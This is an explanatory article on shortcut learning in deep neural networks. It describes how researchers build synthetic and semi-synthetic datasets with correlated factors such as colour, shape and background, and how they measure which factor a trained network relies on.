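# Shortcut learning in deep networks: controlled experiments with correlated factors in synthetic data

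## What shortcut learning is and why it is studied with synthetic data

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system solves a task using a property that merely accompanies the intended one in its training data. The system scores well on similar data but fails when the two properties no longer occur together. Researchers study shortcut learning mostly in deep neural networks, which are programs with many thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that learn a task from examples. Much of what researchers know about it comes from artificial images in which they set every property themselves.

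*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) provides a simple case. Suppose a network learns to sort drawings into three classes, and each class has its own colour, shape and size in the training data. Everything in class 1 is small, everything in class 2 is a triangle, and everything in class 3 is blue. A network that has learned only one of these properties gets every drawing right, and testing it on new drawings made in the same way cannot show which property it learned. Testing it on a small blue triangle can, because the network is going by size if it answers "class 1", by shape if it answers "class 2", and by colour if it answers "class 3".

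*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to answers. Most possible rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts fit the training data and also work on new examples from the same source. They fail only when the test data differ systematically from the training data, and the intended solution is the rule that still works then. Researchers call a test on data from the same source i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) and a test on systematically different data o.o.d. (out of distribution).

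Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three features therefore separated the categories perfectly: shape, number of white pixels, and location. A plain three-layer network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched category, so it had learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the design of the network as well as on the data. Location is the wrong feature only because people intended the network to use shape, and nothing in the training pictures indicates that.

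### Training, labels and factors

A network is a function with adjustable parameters. In classification, every training image comes with a label, the correct answer. Training starts from random parameters: the network makes a prediction, a loss function expresses the gap between prediction and label as a number, and an optimiser changes the parameters to make that number smaller. The standard optimiser is some form of gradient descent. It works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over. What training minimises is the average loss over the n training examples,

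(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where f is the network, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label and L the loss. Only images and labels enter the formula. Two rules that give identical predictions on the training images have identical losses, whatever property each of them depends on. If training nevertheless ends up with one rule and not the other, the cause lies in the network and the optimiser.

To describe the data, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat each image as the product of a set of factors, properties such as colour, shape or size. One of the factors serves as the label. A dataset then comes about in two steps. Somebody, knowingly or not, fixes how often each combination of factor values occurs, and some process turns each combination into an image:

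p(factors, image) = p(factors) × p(image | factors).

A distribution shift in Wiles and colleagues' framework changes the first term and leaves the second the same, so a red heart looks the same but appears more or less often. Their running example uses dSprites, a public collection of simple shapes, with colour added. The training set might contain mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, while the test set contains every combination of colour and shape equally often. Colour and shape are then correlated in training but independent in the test, which they call a spurious correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a version in which colour and shape are perfectly correlated, with only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts in training.

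If the task is to name the shape, then shape is the core factor, which still predicts the label after the shift, and colour is the shortcut factor, which predicts it only as long as the correlation lasts. If the task is to name the colour, the roles are reversed, and a network that relies on colour generalises well. "Spurious" and "shortcut" mean much the same thing in this literature, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, though "spurious" more often describes an accident of dataset construction and "shortcut" a property that networks readily learn to use. In their data, the two factors are correlated and neither predicts the label perfectly, so the statistically best classifier makes some use of both. Some reliance on the shortcut factor is therefore not a mistake, and only reliance beyond that of the best classifier needs explaining.

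### Generative models and diffusion models

A classifier assigns a label to an image. A generative model, as defined in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio, so that it can produce new examples resembling the dataset. It is often trained by adjusting its parameters to make the training examples as probable as possible under the model. Researchers have long hoped that this protects against shortcuts, because a classifier can rely on any factor that separates the classes, whereas a model that has to produce whole images must represent colour, shape and everything else that varies. Geirhos and colleagues make this point but doubt that it is enough, since representing every variation in the training data does not by itself lead to good behaviour outside that data.

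A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. During training, random noise gradually covers each image until nothing of the image is left, and the network learns to reverse this process in small steps. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, forming coarse structure first and fine detail later. An extra signal, such as a label, can steer the process towards a particular kind of image, so an experimenter can request a red square and check what the model produces.

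### Why natural images leave the question open

Nobody has a full list of the factors in a set of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use this to predict pneumonia, which is more common among the patients of some hospitals than of others. The dataset did not record the tokens, and the shortcut became apparent only when the classifier failed at other hospitals. Collecting more data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because such systematic correlations persist even in very large datasets.

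Even a carefully labelled dataset can vary in ways its labels don't record. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled for age, gender and ethnicity. They trained networks on faces for which these factors agreed. The networks scored 100% on new faces of the same kind, but none of the three factors accounted for that score. The researchers suspect that the networks used a further, unlabelled factor. They may be right, but the results have another possible explanation. With two classes, a network that took a majority vote among the three factors would also score 100% whenever they agree, and over all combinations its output would match each single factor only three times out of four. Average accuracies cannot distinguish such a vote from an unlabelled factor, and nobody can build a test for a factor without labels for it.

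Some combinations of factors are also rare or missing in natural photographs. A network that seems to recognise cows can fail when the cow is not standing on grass, but testing this requires pictures of cows in places such as beaches, and there are few. Researchers can try to create the missing combinations. The best-known attempt tested whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely on texture or shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so only 22.1% of the time.

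After more than seven years, researchers still dispute whether those hybrids really set texture against shape, so much of the argument is about the images rather than the networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the borrowed texture also carries colour and bits of local shape, and covers the background as well as the object. They instead suppressed one factor at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the images to suppress texture, and 28% when they cut the images into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. But by their own measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture signal in place and removed about a fifth of the shape signal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original hybrids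 are hard to recognise. When all labels were allowed, convolutional networks predicted the intended shape in 4% of cases and the intended texture in 21%. Restricting the choice to preselected classes raises these figures to 20% and 30%, but half of the answers still match neither and are left out of the comparison.

### What synthetic data offers and what it gives up

In a synthetic dataset, a program draws each image from a list of factor values. The experimenter knows the list, chooses how strongly the factors correlate and can produce any combination. dSprites, for example, contains one picture for every combination of its shapes, sizes, orientations and positions, 737,280 in total. Synthetic images can still have unwanted properties. In the stars-and-moons pictures, the moons happened to be smaller, so the number of white pixels correlated with shape. But the experimenter can easily redraw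 the objects at random sizes and check whether the network still classifies them correctly.

Controlling the data also lets researchers precisely define terms that are otherwise vague. A popular explanation for shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to find simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, complain that "simple" has only been understood intuitively. In photographs of white swans and bears, for example, colour separates the animals with a very simple rule that fails on polar bears. Shape separates nearly all of them with a more complicated rule, but nobody can say how much more complicated. The researchers therefore constructed inputs in which each coordinate is a factor, and defined a factor's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision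 boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy. A factor with one class on the left and the other on the right needs one piece, while a factor whose classes alternate over five bands needs four.

Identifying the best possible classifier also requires constructed data. Hermann and colleagues generate every input from two hidden numbers with a known distribution, one for the core factor and one for the shortcut factor, so they can calculate how much an optimal classifier would rely on each and compare a trained network with it. Other designs need two versions of the same data. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data to work out what each layer contributes. It describes the mechanisms of shortcut learning as still poorly understood.

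Researchers also use synthetic data for practical reasons. *Synbols* (2020), which introduces a generator of low-resolution images, points out that waiting weeks for a result slows research, and that the small classic datasets are fast to train on but offer only one task each. Modern networks exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which leaves little room to compare them. According to *A New Benchmark* (2023), 3D rendering lets researchers make as many images as they like and vary the imaging conditions, without labeling the images by hand.

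Experiments on synthetic data give no assurance that their results carry over to other datasets. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their conclusions do, but say they have not shown it. *A New Benchmark* reports that networks trained only on rendered images do poorly on real ones, but this is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, since the work was meant to produce a usable classifier, not to diagnose shortcut learning. More direct evidence comes from Wiles and colleagues, who trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods on synthetic and real datasets and found that the best method varied by dataset.

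Artificial images may not explain all such disagreement. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, was the second-worst on NICO++, a set of ordinary photographs. By their measure, however, the spurious correlation is not a main source of difficulty in NICO++. The two benchmarks therefore seem to test different things, and two natural datasets could differ in the same way.

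A less obvious drawback is that the experimenter also decides how easy each factor is to see. A drawing of a heart on a black background has a flat, bright colour and a small outline. If a network relies on colour here, the result may apply to colour and shape in general, or only to large bright patches and small outlines. Photographs seldom offer such clean alternatives, and for most real tasks nobody can write down the intended rule.

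Semi-synthetic data, which are real images or text with one controlled factor added, are a compromise between real and fully synthetic data. The experimenter controls the added factor, but whatever else was in the original data is still there. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and ImageNet to which researchers have added an obvious shortcut. It also lists CLEVR-Hans, a fully synthetic set of rendered scenes in which the colour or shape of objects correlates with the class.

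## Building a training set with correlated factors

An experimenter chooses the factors and gives each the same number of values, so that no factor starts with an advantage. The experimenter then fixes which of their values appear together in training, randomises everything else, and keeps the combinations left out of training for testing.

Take colour, shape and size, with three values each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The experimenter numbers the values of every factor from 1 to 3 and keeps only the combinations whose three numbers are equal. That leaves small red squares, medium green triangles and large blue ellipses, with the labels 1, 2 and 3. The other 24 combinations never occur in training. Here are the three training combinations and two of the others, with the label that each factor would give them:

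| Drawing | In training? | By colour | By shape | By size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small red square | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| medium green triangle | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| large blue ellipse | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| small blue triangle | no | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| small red triangle | no | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the 24 combinations are more informative than the rest. All three of their numbers differ, as in the small blue triangle, so any answer points to a single factor. In the other 18, two factors share a number, so some answers are ambiguous. For example, a network that answers "1" to a small red triangle could be using colour or size.

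Position and orientation are not chosen factors here, so the program picks them at random for every image. If it put all the triangles on the left, position would also predict the label. The experimenter also holds out some images of the three training combinations to check that the network has learned the original task, because its answers to new combinations mean little if it hasn't.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners

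Scimeca and colleagues turned this procedure into a general design and named it after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people can change the rule by which they sort cards. Difficulty in changing the rule may indicate a problem in the frontal lobes. The version for networks also uses examples that fit several rules, but the experimenter doesn't change the rule midway. The experimenter trains the network once and then finds out which rule it has learned.

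With two factors, write Xᵢⱼ for an image with colour i and shape j, where i and j run from 1 to L. The same images can serve for two tasks, depending on the labels:

D_colour = all pairs (Xᵢⱼ, i)

D_shape = all pairs (Xᵢⱼ, j)

D_diag = all pairs (Xᵢᵢ, i)

If the combinations form a grid with colours as rows and shapes as columns, D_diag contains only the diagonal cells, hence the name "diagonal training set". Labelling these cells by colour or by shape gives the same dataset. With K factors, the full grid has L^K cells and the diagonal has L, all weighted equally. The fully labelled sets, one per factor, are mainly used in testing to measure the unbiased accuracy for each factor. The researchers also trained on them when they needed a network that had definitely learned a less favoured factor.

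They mainly used dSprites, which has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. They added four colours (white, red, green and blue), for a total of 2,949,120 images of 64 × 64 pixels. For each experiment they selected some of the factors and set L, the number of values per factor, to the smallest number any of them had. They dropped surplus values of the other factors and cut continuous factors such as orientation into intervals that made the classes equally large. An experiment that includes shape can have only three values per factor, so one of the colours and three of the sizes go unused.

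If the factors are colour, shape and size, each combination has 40 × 32 × 32 = 40,960 versions. The three diagonal combinations provide 122,880 images and the other 24 provide 983,040. Adding orientation as a fourth factor raises the number of combinations to 81, but only three are diagonal.

### Full or partial correlation

In a diagonal training set, every factor predicts the label perfectly, so the factors can be compared on equal terms. The drawback is that when an image's factors point to different labels, as with a small blue triangle, the training data don't determine which label is correct, so no answer can be counted as wrong.

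When two factors are only partly correlated, the training labels can favour one over the other. Suppose that the label follows shape in all of 10,000 drawings and that colour agrees with it in 90% of them. A network that relies on colour misclassifies 1,000 training examples, while one that relies on shape misclassifies none. Researchers can use this design to measure how much contrary evidence it takes to stop a network relying on an easy factor, but not to compare factors on equal terms, because one predicts the label better. A network can also memorise the exceptions instead of learning from them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), a ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but was only 60% accurate on new images from the group it found hardest.

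*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to loosen a perfect correlation on a three-by-three grid of factor values. The first lets 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images break the pairing, so that every combination occurs in training, and tests on the rare ones. The second adds one, two or three whole combinations to the diagonal and tests on combinations that are still missing, of which every class keeps at least one. Only the second method tests whether a network can handle a pairing it has never seen. All versions have 43,740 training images, so a network that sees more combinations does not also see more data.

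The researchers also built a mixed case, in which the digit 2 is always blue while the digits 3 and 4 are each red or green equally often. They compare it to a world where school buses are always yellow but cars come in many colours. The design tests whether a network can learn from the cars that colour does not determine the type of vehicle, and apply this to a red bus.

The experimenter must also decide whether the validation set, used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, should keep the training set's correlation. Eulig and colleagues kept it. Sagawa and colleagues removed it, but note that in practice a validation set would usually be skewed like the training data, which would make tuning for the rare groups harder and noisier. A balanced validation set reveals which factor is the core one, even if the network never trains on that set.

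### Fully synthetic images

dSprites is the simplest of the standard image sets, with one flat shape on a black background. Shapes3D applies the same principle to a rendered room with a single object in it. The floor, the wall and the object each have ten possible colours, and the object has eight sizes and four shapes. With fifteen viewing angles this makes 480,000 images, again one for every combination. Its advantage for studying shortcuts is that three of the factors are colours, so an experimenter can correlate the object's shape with a colour that belongs to something else in the picture.

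Eulig and colleagues' DiagViB-6 has six factors: position (9 values), hue (6), lightness (4), size (5), shape (10) and texture (5), which give 54,000 combinations. The shapes are handwritten digits from MNIST. The program turns a digit into a stencil and picks two colours of the same hue but different lightness. It mixes them according to the light and dark parts of a texture such as wood or brick, then resizes the object and places it on a grey background. Each experiment uses three values of every factor, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Two factors correlate and the other four vary freely.

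Each factor value in DiagViB-6 covers a range of appearances. "Red" covers 30 degrees of the colour circle, and the shape "2" includes many people's handwriting. In dSprites, by contrast, all hearts of the same size and orientation are identical apart from their position, so a network might recognise them by a detail that a slightly different heart would lack.

### Semi-synthetic images

Colored MNIST, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the recipe from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get 1. The program flips this label with 25% probability to obtain the final label. It then flips a copy of the final label with a second probability, and colours the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0. This second probability is 20% for one half of the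 training images, 10% for the other half and 90% for the test images.

The digit thus predicts the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour predicts it 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. When the two disagree in training, colour is more often right. A network that always follows colour is using the most accurate rule available for the pooled training data, so its failure in the test is not evidence that it prefers easy factors. The dataset was designed to test a remedy that exploits the difference between the two halves of the training data, and it is better suited to that than to studying preferences.

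How the program creates the correlation also matters. In a variant from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), the program colours each digit at random, then keeps the image with a probability of 90% if colour and label match and 10% if they do not. Colour and label then agree as often as in one half of the original training data, but colour adds no information about the label for a network that can recognise the digit. In the original recipe, the program chooses the colour from the label after the random flips, so colour helps to predict which labels were flipped.

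In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how well a factor predicts the label separately from how hard it is to learn. They again flipped some labels to make the digit less predictive. They also assigned each image to one of two environments with opposite colour codes, so that red marks label 1 in the first and label 0 in the second. If 75% of the images come from the first environment, colour alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and if half do, it is no better than chance.

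The third factor is a watermark, a column of 32 on-or-off pixels at the right edge of the image. The program picks it from a bank of K random patterns in the first environment and from a different bank of K in the second. The pattern indicates which colour code applies, so a network can use it to compute the label exactly, but it must memorise 2K patterns to do so. Raising K makes the watermark harder to learn without making it less predictive.

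Shah and colleagues built MNIST-CIFAR by placing handwritten digits from MNIST above photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. MNIST-CIFAR has two classes, zeros above cars and ones above trucks, so either half of an image predicts the label perfectly. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to ten classes by pairing each digit with one class of photographs.

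Because the two factors occupy separate halves of the image, an experimenter can swap one half without changing the other. Yunis (2026) still tests networks this way in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. The separation also makes the images unlike most real ones, where an object's colour and shape come from the same pixels. In these images, a network can ignore the photograph by ignoring half of the pixels.

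Waterbirds images are closer to ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a bird species dataset that includes an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Other researchers use a version with perfect correlation, which *AIM* (2025) calls the most extreme challenge.

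Fully synthetic images are better for a first study of which of the correlated factors networks rely on, because the experimenter can account for everything in the images. Semi-synthetic images become useful for testing whether a result holds under realistic variation.

### Numeric vectors instead of images

Some researchers give the network a list of numbers instead of images. Shah and colleagues use 50 numbers per example. In one of their datasets, the first number is the simple factor, which lies between −1 and −0.1 for one class and between 0.1 and 1 for the other. Each of the other 49 is a factor with five bands of values that alternate between the classes. To make the simple factor less predictive, the researchers move its value into the gap between −0.1 and 0.1 for a fraction p of the examples, regardless of class. The best possible accuracy from that factor alone is then 1 − p/2,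 or 95% if p is 10%. Finally, they rotate the data at random, so that each number the network receives is a mixture of all 50 factors and the network cannot read the simple factor from a single input.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Only four inputs are possible, so it is possible to calculate what a training method should do with them. But the two bits are equally easy to read, while in the images red and green are much easier to tell apart than a 4 and a 9. If networks take the shortcut because colour is easier to learn, the two-bit version leaves out the cause. Hermann and colleagues' generator also starts from two numbers, but it has a separate setting for how easily a network can extract each one.

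### How construction goes wrong

Symmetric shapes can make orientation labels ambiguous. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so dSprites contains identical-looking squares with different orientation labels. No network can learn such labels, and an experimenter might conclude that networks tend not to use orientation. Scimeca and colleagues gave squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees the same label. Squares then have labels in only a quarter of the circle, while hearts have labels across all of it. Dividing the full circle into three equal classes would then put every square in the first class and correlate orientation with shape. Using only angles within a quarter turn for all shapes would be simpler.

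Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, contains a labelling error. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the original script searches for parts of species names, and so counts the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds because "Western" contains "tern". Since the script puts 95% of supposed waterbirds on water, most of these landbirds appear on water with the label "waterbird". The error is small, but it rewards the shortcut because a network can match the label on these images by using the background, while recognising the bird leads to the wrong answer.

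A network may also learn one of the factors poorly. To check for this, Eulig and colleagues first trained on data without correlations. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached at least 99% accuracy on five factors but only 62% on texture, where guessing gives 33%. If such a network ignores texture when another factor is available, the reason may be that it is bad at recognising texture. The spacing of each factor's values also affects the results. Neighbouring hues in DiagViB-6 are 60 degrees apart on the colour circle, while neighbouring sizes differ by a fifth or less. The researchers averaged over five random selections of values, but they note that their choice of values is arbitrary and that their results do not rank factors in general.

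A factor is at a disadvantage if it has more or fewer values than there are classes. With three classes and only two colours, two classes must share a colour, so a network that uses only colour can correctly classify at most two thirds of a balanced training set. With four colours, one class has two colours, so the network has to learn an extra rule.

Unbalanced classes have a similar effect, because networks tend to favour factors that work well on the most common class. If 80% of the drawings were large blue ellipses, colour could have an advantage merely because blue was easy to spot. In Waterbirds, labelling every training image "landbird" is correct about 77% of the time.

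The hardest error to notice is an unintended factor that also predicts the label. Sometimes a bug introduces one, for example by drawing each class in a different corner of the image. To check for such a factor, the experimenter can shuffle all the intended factors so that none of them predicts the label, then train a network on the result. If the network still does better than chance on new images, something else in them predicts the label.

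This check misses cues that are by-products of the intended factors. In the coloured dSprites, a white shape is brighter than a red one of the same size, so a network that seems to use colour could be partly using brightness. Shuffling the colours would also shuffle the brightness. In Waterbirds, the water backgrounds tend to be bluer than the forests, so a network that relies on the background may be responding to blue rather than to water. The experimenter has to anticipate such by-products and control them separately, for instance by choosing colours of equal brightness.

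## Measuring which factor a trained network uses

To summarise how a network trained on a diagonal training set answers all the factor combinations, Scimeca and colleagues calculate an unbiased accuracy for each factor. With K factors of L values each, the unbiased accuracy of a network f for factor k is

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k],

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations, X is a random image of the combination (i₁, …, i_K), and i_k is the label that factor k gives it. (The paper prints the exponent as a lower-case k, but the sum has L^K terms.)

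A network that always predicts the label that matches the colour scores 1 for colour and 1/L for every other factor. Each shape, for example, is equally common among images of any one colour, so shape and colour match the same label in 1/L of the images. A network therefore cannot score 1 for more than one factor.

Most networks are less clear-cut. Take three colours and three shapes, and a network that gives these answers:

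| | Square (1) | Triangle (2) | Ellipse (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The network's answers in the three diagonal cells are right under either labelling. Of its other six answers, four follow colour and two follow shape, so it scores (3 + 4)/9 = 7/9 for colour and (3 + 2)/9 = 5/9 for shape. The diagonal cells count towards both scores and raise them both. Subtracting 1/3 and dividing by 2/3 corrects for this and gives 2/3 and 1/3, the shares of off-diagonal answers that follow each factor. The two uncorrected scores add up to 12/9, the maximum on this grid. A lower sum would mean that some answers matched neither factor, perhaps because the network was guessing or using an unlabelled factor.

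This network recognises red and green and sorts everything else by shape, but other behaviour could produce the same scores. A network might use whichever factor is clearer in a given image, so that its answers vary within a cell. Or the scores might be averages over several networks that each use only one factor. If two thirds of them use colour and one third use shape, the averages are again 7/9 and 5/9. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the answers for each cell and each network. Mixed reliance does seem to occur, because Marty and colleagues' theory predicted abrupt switches between factors as the training set grew, but their networks shifted gradually.

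With two factors and only two classes, the scores are less informative because any answer on an off-diagonal example matches one of the factors. A network that answered at random on those examples would score 3/4 for both factors.

### Worst-group accuracy

Unbiased accuracy suits diagonal training sets, where no factor is more correct than another. If the task has a core factor, a more useful measure is often the network's accuracy when the shortcut factor points to the wrong label. Researchers group examples by both label and shortcut factor value, and report the lowest accuracy in any group.

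Waterbirds has four groups, since each of the two kinds of bird can appear against a water or land background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that ordinary training gives a mean accuracy of 98.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. They weight the mean by how common each group is in training, so the rare groups in which bird and background don't match have little effect on it.

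With two classes, a network that always follows the shortcut factor scores 50% on unbiased accuracy for the core factor but 0% on worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 0% on Dominoes, a family of datasets that pair the digits from MNIST-CIFAR with several kinds of harder pictures, when the digit perfectly predicted the training label.

A network can have low worst-group accuracy without using the shortcut. For example, a network that classified every bird as a landbird would score 0% in its worst group, and some groups may contain harder images. Comparing accuracy across all the groups helps, because relying on the background lowers accuracy for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

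### Isolating or shuffling one factor

In Marty and colleagues' training set of coloured digits with watermarks, the digit, colour and watermark each predict the label to a different degree. The researchers made three additional test sets, each with only one of these factors predicting the label. If accuracy on the colour set is near chance, the network is not using colour. Unbiased accuracy is a special case of this test, since only colour predicts the label in a full grid labelled by colour. When no factor predicts the label perfectly, the network's reliance on a factor is compared with the optimal classifier's, as in the work of Hermann and colleagues.

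A shuffling test instead starts from ordinary test images and breaks one correlation. The experimenter gives each image the colour of another image chosen at random and leaves the label and everything else unchanged. Each colour remains as common as before but no longer predicts the label. The drop in accuracy indicates how much the network's normal performance depends on colour. If the network uses only colour and the classes are equally common, accuracy falls to 1/L.

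On a diagonal test set with two factors, shuffling gives the same information as unbiased accuracy. Shuffling the colours makes all combinations equally common while the labels still follow shape, so the accuracy after shuffling is the unbiased accuracy for shape. The accuracy of the network in the table would fall from 100% to 5/9 with shuffled colours and to 7/9 with shuffled shapes.

With three factors, shuffling one at a time can fail to detect reliance. If a network takes a majority vote of the factors, shuffling any one of them doesn't change its accuracy, because the other two still agree, so the network appears to use none of them. Shah and colleagues therefore also shuffle every factor except the one of interest. In their two-class data, they conclude that a network relies exclusively on one factor if shuffling it reduces accuracy to 50% and shuffling all the others leaves accuracy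 unchanged.

They also check the logits, which are the raw scores behind the network's answers. Suppose a network adds up evidence from colour and shape but always gives colour three times the weight. Shuffling shape then changes the logits but never the answer, because colour always outweighs shape. Someone looking only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the network ignores shape.

### Representing a factor without using it

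A network can contain information that its answers do not depend on. Researchers use a linear probe to check what information a network contains. They freeze the trained network, record the activations (the numbers a layer produces for each image), and train a linear classifier to predict a factor from them. If the classifier succeeds, the factor is decodable from that layer.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in all combinations. They could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. An untrained network has not learned to use colour, so decodability alone is not evidence of use. After they trained networks to classify one factor, probes generally decoded the others less accurately than in the untrained network, but still better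 than chance.

In another experiment, they trained small networks on lists of 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy factor, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which depends on whether two bits differ. To measure which factor a network used, they tested it on data in which only one factor predicted the label. Probes could recover the easy factor fairly well even when it was useless for the task. Probes could recover the hard factor reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did not do much better. So in this experiment, decoding the hard factor was good evidence that the network used it, but decoding the easy factor was not.

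Research on retraining the last layer found that networks often represent the core factor well even when they hardly use it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, which is below chance. The same networks reached 94% on images with plain grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of networks trained on grey backgrounds.

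These networks had trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. The Dominoes networks had no such pretraining. The researchers replaced each Dominoes network's last layer, which turns the activations into an answer, with a new one trained on data with groups of equal size. Although the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, the new layer recovered the core factor with high accuracy when the lower picture was a digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, this worked well only if 1% or 5% of the original training images had broken the correlation.

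The two groups' results are compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that a network can suppress a predictive factor in some constructed datasets, but argue that in many practical cases it learns the core factor and the last layer gives it too little weight. However, a retrained last layer may still use the shortcut along with the core factor. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

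How strongly a network represents a factor is not a good measure of how much it uses that factor either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard factor through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, so they must have used both. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy factor explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

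Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks process an image as a set of patches. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count in the patches showing objects, but replacing those patches' activations with activations from another image changed the answer. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these patches, but the same replacement did not affect the answer.

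The result also depends on how researchers fit the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, can decode a quantity along directions in the activations that the network does not use. A better test is to change or remove the information and see whether the network behaves differently. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that did this by deleting what a probe had found, and notes that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. Synthetic data makes such interventions easy because the experimenter can redraw the same object in a different colour.

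### How measurements mislead

Accuracies are hard to interpret without the chance level. With two classes, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, but with seven it is far above the 14.3% expected by chance. Ratios of accuracies don't show how far each one is above chance. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% accuracy for shape and 2% for texture gets the same shape-bias score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first barely recognises either.

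A network can also lose accuracy because the test images are unfamiliar. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on birds against plain grey, so the networks could not learn from the training set that backgrounds predict birds. On ordinary Waterbirds images, these networks still had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of networks trained with the usual 95% correlation. Judged by worst-group accuracy alone, both kinds of network would seem to rely equally on the background.

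Blanking out a factor can also be misleading. In Dominoes, a black rectangle in place of the digit is closer to a 1 than to a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so a network that relies on the digit may favor the class paired with 1. Replacing the digit with a randomly chosen one avoids this problem.

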